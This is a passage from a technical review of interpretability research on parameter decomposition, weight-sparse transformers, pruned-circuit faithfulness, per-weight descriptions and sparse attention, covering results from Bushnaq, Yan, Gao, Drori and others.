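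Another weakness is that the components depend on the decomposition's random seed. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different seeds and matched each component to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was only 0.28. This is far above the 0.01 for untrained components, but most components still have no close match. Reading and writing directions matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5, and transcoders with their usual training reached 0.6 to 0.8.

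Their answer is that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. This is possible, and other methods for finding circuits have the same problem. But if that is true, a component from one run can't be called the model's own mechanism. The total number of components is a more reliable result than the identity of any one of them.

### Weights that belong to two circuits at once

Parameter decomposition assumes that a model's weights are a sum of what each mechanism contributes. Olah and colleagues' counterexample from the previous section, in which a single weight of 2 implements two doubling circuits, directly challenges this assumption.

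It is easy to work out what a method like VPD would do here. It needs two components $a$ and $b$ with $a + b = 2$. Suppose only $a$ is important for the first feature. The output must then be correct whatever fraction $r$ of $b$ remains:

$$a + r\,b = 2 \quad\text{for every } r \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

This is possible only if $b$ is 0 and $a$ is 2, so the method would find one component and mark it as important for both features. It would describe the weights correctly but count two circuits as one.

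The same thing happens with the five features arranged in a pentagon. A layer that doubles all of them is the matrix that doubles every vector in the plane. This matrix has rank two, so two components are enough to describe it, but nearly every feature needs both. Five separate doubling circuits would add up to a matrix that multiplies every vector by five instead of two.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Some components in their decompositions seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The frequency term can separate the two computations if the weights are a sum of two parts, but not if both circuits use the same weight, as in the counterexample. A researcher could still handle a component with two computations by giving it one label for each sign of the reading.

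This objection weakens the conclusion about rank. If circuits often share weights in this way, the 848 alive components in layer 1 could serve many more than 848 circuits. The count still limits the rank of the decomposition's version of the layer, but not how many different things the layer does. Circuits can also share neurons without sharing weights in this way. In the hand-built networks that hold many small circuits, for example, the large matrix is exactly the sum of the circuits' own matrices. It isn't known which arrangement is more common in trained models.

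### Few connections instead of few components

Yan and colleagues proposed a different way to split the weights in August 2026. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, approximates each matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly or partly zeros, $W \approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one unit, as in VPD, but the unit connects to only some of the coordinates on each side. The method minimises

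$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2$$

with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries, where $h$ is a typical input to the matrix, written as a row vector. It doesn't need an importance function, because every unit runs on every input. Researchers look for small circuits only afterwards, by ranking the units for a particular task.

This requires far less data than the learned alternatives. On one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 Small, a few thousand tokens were enough for a close match, while the alternatives needed about a million. The original VPD never matched the other methods closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so Yan and colleagues used a variant trained to reproduce the matrix's output. On four tasks, including the names task, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from this variant or from transcoders. The same held for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

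The method builds in sparse connections, so an advantage by that measure isn't surprising. In a more informative control experiment, Yan and colleagues also split the GPT-2 matrix exactly, once by singular value decomposition and once with a random rotation. Both versions needed more connections for the same effect on each task. So the smaller circuits come from the zeros, and not merely from splitting the matrix into rank-one units.

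Low rank isn't the reason either. In an experiment with all 12 MLP output matrices of GPT-2 Small, the method used 9,208 units, or about 767 per matrix, which is almost the full rank of 768. The method keeps the rank high and makes the connections sparse, whereas VPD allows dense connections and uses few components at a time.

Replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small was harder, because the errors built up from layer to layer. The resulting model had about 32% as many nonzero weights as the original matrices and a loss of 3.90. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned the nonzero entries, keeping the zeros fixed, and the loss fell to 3.44. The fine-tuned version no longer purely describes the original model, because fine-tuning adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for what the factorisation lost.

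The count of connections also depends on the axes used for the residual stream. An MLP output matrix writes to this stream, and rotating the stream could change how many connections each unit needs without changing what the model does. Yan and colleagues say that their units aren't unique and can vary with the calibration data, the starting point and the number of zeros. They present the resulting circuits as explanations of particular tasks under a particular test. They also cite Hendrycks and Hiscott, who doubt that a large model has any compact explanation, and say that their method doesn't resolve this doubt.

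## What happens when a model is trained with almost all its weights at zero?

The methods described so far start with a dense model and look for something sparse inside it. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and checked whether the circuits became small and readable. In a circuit diagram of such a model, an arrow can stand for a single weight, and few other nonzero weights exist that could be missing from the diagram.

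### How training keeps the weights at zero

After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep the same fraction of entries in every matrix. Training still computes gradients for the zeroed entries, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The models start out dense, and the fraction of nonzero weights falls to its target over the first half of training.

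The embeddings and biases are sparse too. The one dense part is a table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store which pairs of tokens are common.

The zeros also give the residual stream preferred axes, because rotating the stream would make zero weights nonzero. If a concept is spread over 50 coordinates, every neuron that reads it needs 50 nonzero weights, so training favours putting the concept on one coordinate.

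### How pruning finds a circuit

Most of the models have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by larger language models, then tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark.

A node in these circuits is a single neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one coordinate of the residual stream where a block reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

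To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give every node an on-off switch. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training data. Gradient descent sets the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A switch has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and token position, so the circuit describes the whole task, unlike an attribution graph.

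### The string-closing circuit

The string task has the smallest circuit that they explain in full, apart from a simplified one for brackets. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one MLP neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

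The query at the last token is a positive constant $q$. If $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at an earlier token $j$, the head's output is

$$\sum_j \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q k_m}}\; v_j$$

Suppose $qk_j$ is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of the 99 other tokens. The opening mark then gets 80% of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the output is 0.8 or −0.8.

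The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. As in the dense models discussed earlier, one layer writes a signal that a much later layer reads through different weights, but here a person can follow every weight involved.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope someone could find the circuit without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied closely. The main channels in a circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100 connections. Those in a bracket-counting circuit have 283, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The team chose all three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

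### A circuit that predicts mistakes

The bracket-counting circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If a later head detects that this average is above a threshold, the model closes the list with two brackets.

This method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model does fail this way. They also made it close too many brackets by putting unmatched ones in a comment before the list.

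These results are better evidence than a high score on the original task, because the circuit led to correct predictions about new kinds of input. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may be averaging too, but a different mechanism could also do worse on longer lists.

### Smaller circuits at a high cost

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues ablated only a task's circuit, performance on that task dropped sharply, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

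Their main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. In a dense model, every neuron in the circuit connects to every stream coordinate that the circuit keeps, so four times as many nodes can give 16 times as many edges. The ratio of edge counts therefore reflects both how many parts a task needs and how densely those parts connect.

When the model's total size was fixed, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. One reason is that the position of a nonzero weight also carries information. If one entry in a thousand is nonzero, specifying the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, on top of the bits for its value.

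Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of comparable ability, partly because of hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. Scattered nonzero weights don't suit the fast units, so it is usually quicker to multiply all the zeros as well than to skip them. The extra compute therefore doesn't directly measure how much ability a model loses by having fewer connections.

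Gao and colleagues don't expect this kind of sparse model ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they repeat this limit in the 2026 conference version. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists both the amount of compute required and the size limit as current problems. Even in small models, circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other things.

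The main benefit is that the connections are guaranteed to be sparse. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a simple way to rule out interference weights, though "at a terrible cost".

### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

In February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories, and reported the results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The first task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The second was a version of the names task, in which "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should be followed by "him". The third was to choose between a question mark and a full stop.

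On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so these results don't depend on the advantage that sparse models get when edges are counted.

Drori then found four signs that the circuits didn't reflect what the full models were doing.

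Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss when the words to predict were "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsensical rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

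A circuit could also leave out an important step. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept were active almost only on names.

Pruning changed what some nodes represented. In the pruned model, one node distinguished questions from other sentences and lowered the question mark's score accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

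Finally, many circuits generalised differently from the model. The prompts used for pruning the names circuit always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could answer correctly either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. One full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on the second rule. Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random seeds. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss found only the second rule.

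Normalisation, which can partly hide the loss of a head, may also explain some of these results. Suppose the full model's stream has 10 units in the direction of the right answer and 50 in an unrelated direction, so the answer's share of the length is 0.20. A circuit that keeps 1 of the 10 units and 3 of the 50 unrelated units has a share of 0.32, so it looks more confident than the full model even though it has lost most of the evidence. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation isn't the only problem.

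It's unclear how far these criticisms apply to the original circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages might have been more faithful, but they would have required around 100 nodes for the "he" or "she" task. A commenter on the post, apparently from Gao and colleagues' team, praised the work and found the examples of changed roles very clear, but said that averages had generally given smaller circuits than zeros in their experiments. Another commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the remaining nodes to delete, as VPD does.

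Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. A stricter test sets each supposedly irrelevant node to values it takes on other text, instead of to its average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but does not reject sparse training. The bracket circuit is better supported than Drori's circuits because it correctly predicted mistakes in the full model. The 16-fold average has no such support, since it comes from automatic pruning. Nobody has yet shown that it would hold under a method that also required the circuits to be faithful.

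### Describing one weight at a time

If the individual weights are understandable, pruning isn't necessary. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether they are in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one MLP weight to zero, found where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places. Each description was a short Python function, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

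To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ was true:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}_f - \text{loss}_0}{\text{loss}_{\text{removed}} - \text{loss}_0}$$

Here $\text{loss}_0$ is the original loss and $\text{loss}_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. The second test does the reverse of the first, keeping the weight only where $f$ is false. A good description has a high recovery in the first test and a low one in the second. To pass, the recovery has to be at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and $f$ can't be true at more than half of all positions. For example, if removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, but the rise is only 0.0001 in the first test and 0.0008 in the second, the recoveries are 0.9 and 0.2, which meet both thresholds.

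The stricter of their two measures on new text requires a weight to pass reliably across ten separate samples:

| Model | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the same work, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Both ranges match the first column.

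Among the weights whose removal affects the loss most, about a quarter pass reliably in the sparse models. Switching from the default language model to another changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

The weight descriptions can reveal details that are missing from a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Some weights can't be described well without earlier tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best description based only on the current token scored −0.98, where the passing score is 0.75. Letting the description use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83.

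At least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still have no reliable description. Some of these weights may have a clear role that a short Python function can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. Describing when a weight matters also doesn't explain what it does.

The low figures for dense models show that single weights are poor units for explaining a dense model, but they don't show that the model lacks simple parts in some other basis. Single weights in a dense model usually have tiny effects, which are harder to measure and describe. A weight that reads from or writes to the residual stream also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

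### Making a trained model sparse

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried to make existing models sparse. Yan and colleagues compared their factorised version of GPT-2 Small with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights in their attention and MLP blocks. The factorised version reached a loss of 3.44 after about 21 million tokens of fitting and fine-tuning, while the model trained from scratch reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

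The comparison favours the factorised version in two ways. Its token count leaves out GPT-2's original training, and the sparse-trained model had about a third as many nonzero weights as a dense one, far more than one in a thousand. The two had circuits of broadly similar size on two tasks. On the names task and a code documentation task, deleting the sparse-trained model's supposed circuit did almost no damage or even helped, while deleting the factorised version's circuits hurt performance.

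A different approach leaves the weights dense and makes attention sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate between every pair of token positions in each head. A closed gate blocks all information between the two positions. They fine-tuned the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss near a target. If the loss was below the target, the pressure to close gates increased.

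GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections between positions, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Both models could therefore predict text nearly as well without most of their ordinary attention, at least after they had adapted.

The circuits also became smaller. On a task that required copying a string of letters, explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer took 61 heads before the change and 9 afterwards. Across all tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

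Draye and colleagues also used their method to trace the attention that attribution graphs leave unexplained. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads accounted for 80% of the influence of the features for "large" on the answer "small". In the original GPT-2, it took more than forty heads to account for the same share.

This is good evidence that dense weights can support a very sparse flow of information between tokens. But fine-tuning can reorganise a model, so the 9-head copying circuit may not have existed among the original 61 heads.

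### From sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues trained transformers that learned to close strings and count brackets with very few connections, so those behaviours don't require a dense model. A dense model may still produce them differently, because ordinary training doesn't penalise extra connections.

Gao and colleagues connect sparse and dense models through superposition, which they describe as a dense model approximating a much larger, untangled sparse network. This hypothesis motivates their work but is not one of its results. Given the earlier limits on computing in superposition, the sparse network could be much wider than the dense one but couldn't carry out many more independent operations. The sparse version of a model with 8 billion weights might still need billions of nonzero weights, far more than anyone has trained this way.

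To test the connection directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one. Before every attention and MLP block, a pair of maps called a bridge converts each model's activations into the other's. Training also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge once and finish in the other. These hybrids are trained to match the dense model's predictions.

The bridges translate a change to one node in the sparse model into a change to the dense model's activations. Gao and colleagues tried this with four-layer models. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark and applied the change that would turn "double" into "single" in the sparse model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, which tested whether a line of code should end with a colon.

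These two results show that the dense model uses a direction that encodes the type of quotation mark, and that the bridge can find it. The dense model may still compute this information through different steps than the sparse one, because a bridged model could do well in training by reaching the right activations through any steps.

Gao and colleagues also found that dense and sparse models predict largely the same tokens poorly. The overlap is about as large as that between two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence of shared circuits, since some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

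Researchers have suggested two ways to make progress despite the large amount of compute that sparse training needs. One is to train interpretable sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in dense models. The other, which would need much less compute, is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. Researchers would still have to check that the sparse model had learned the frontier model's mechanism, especially before relying on it in a safety case.
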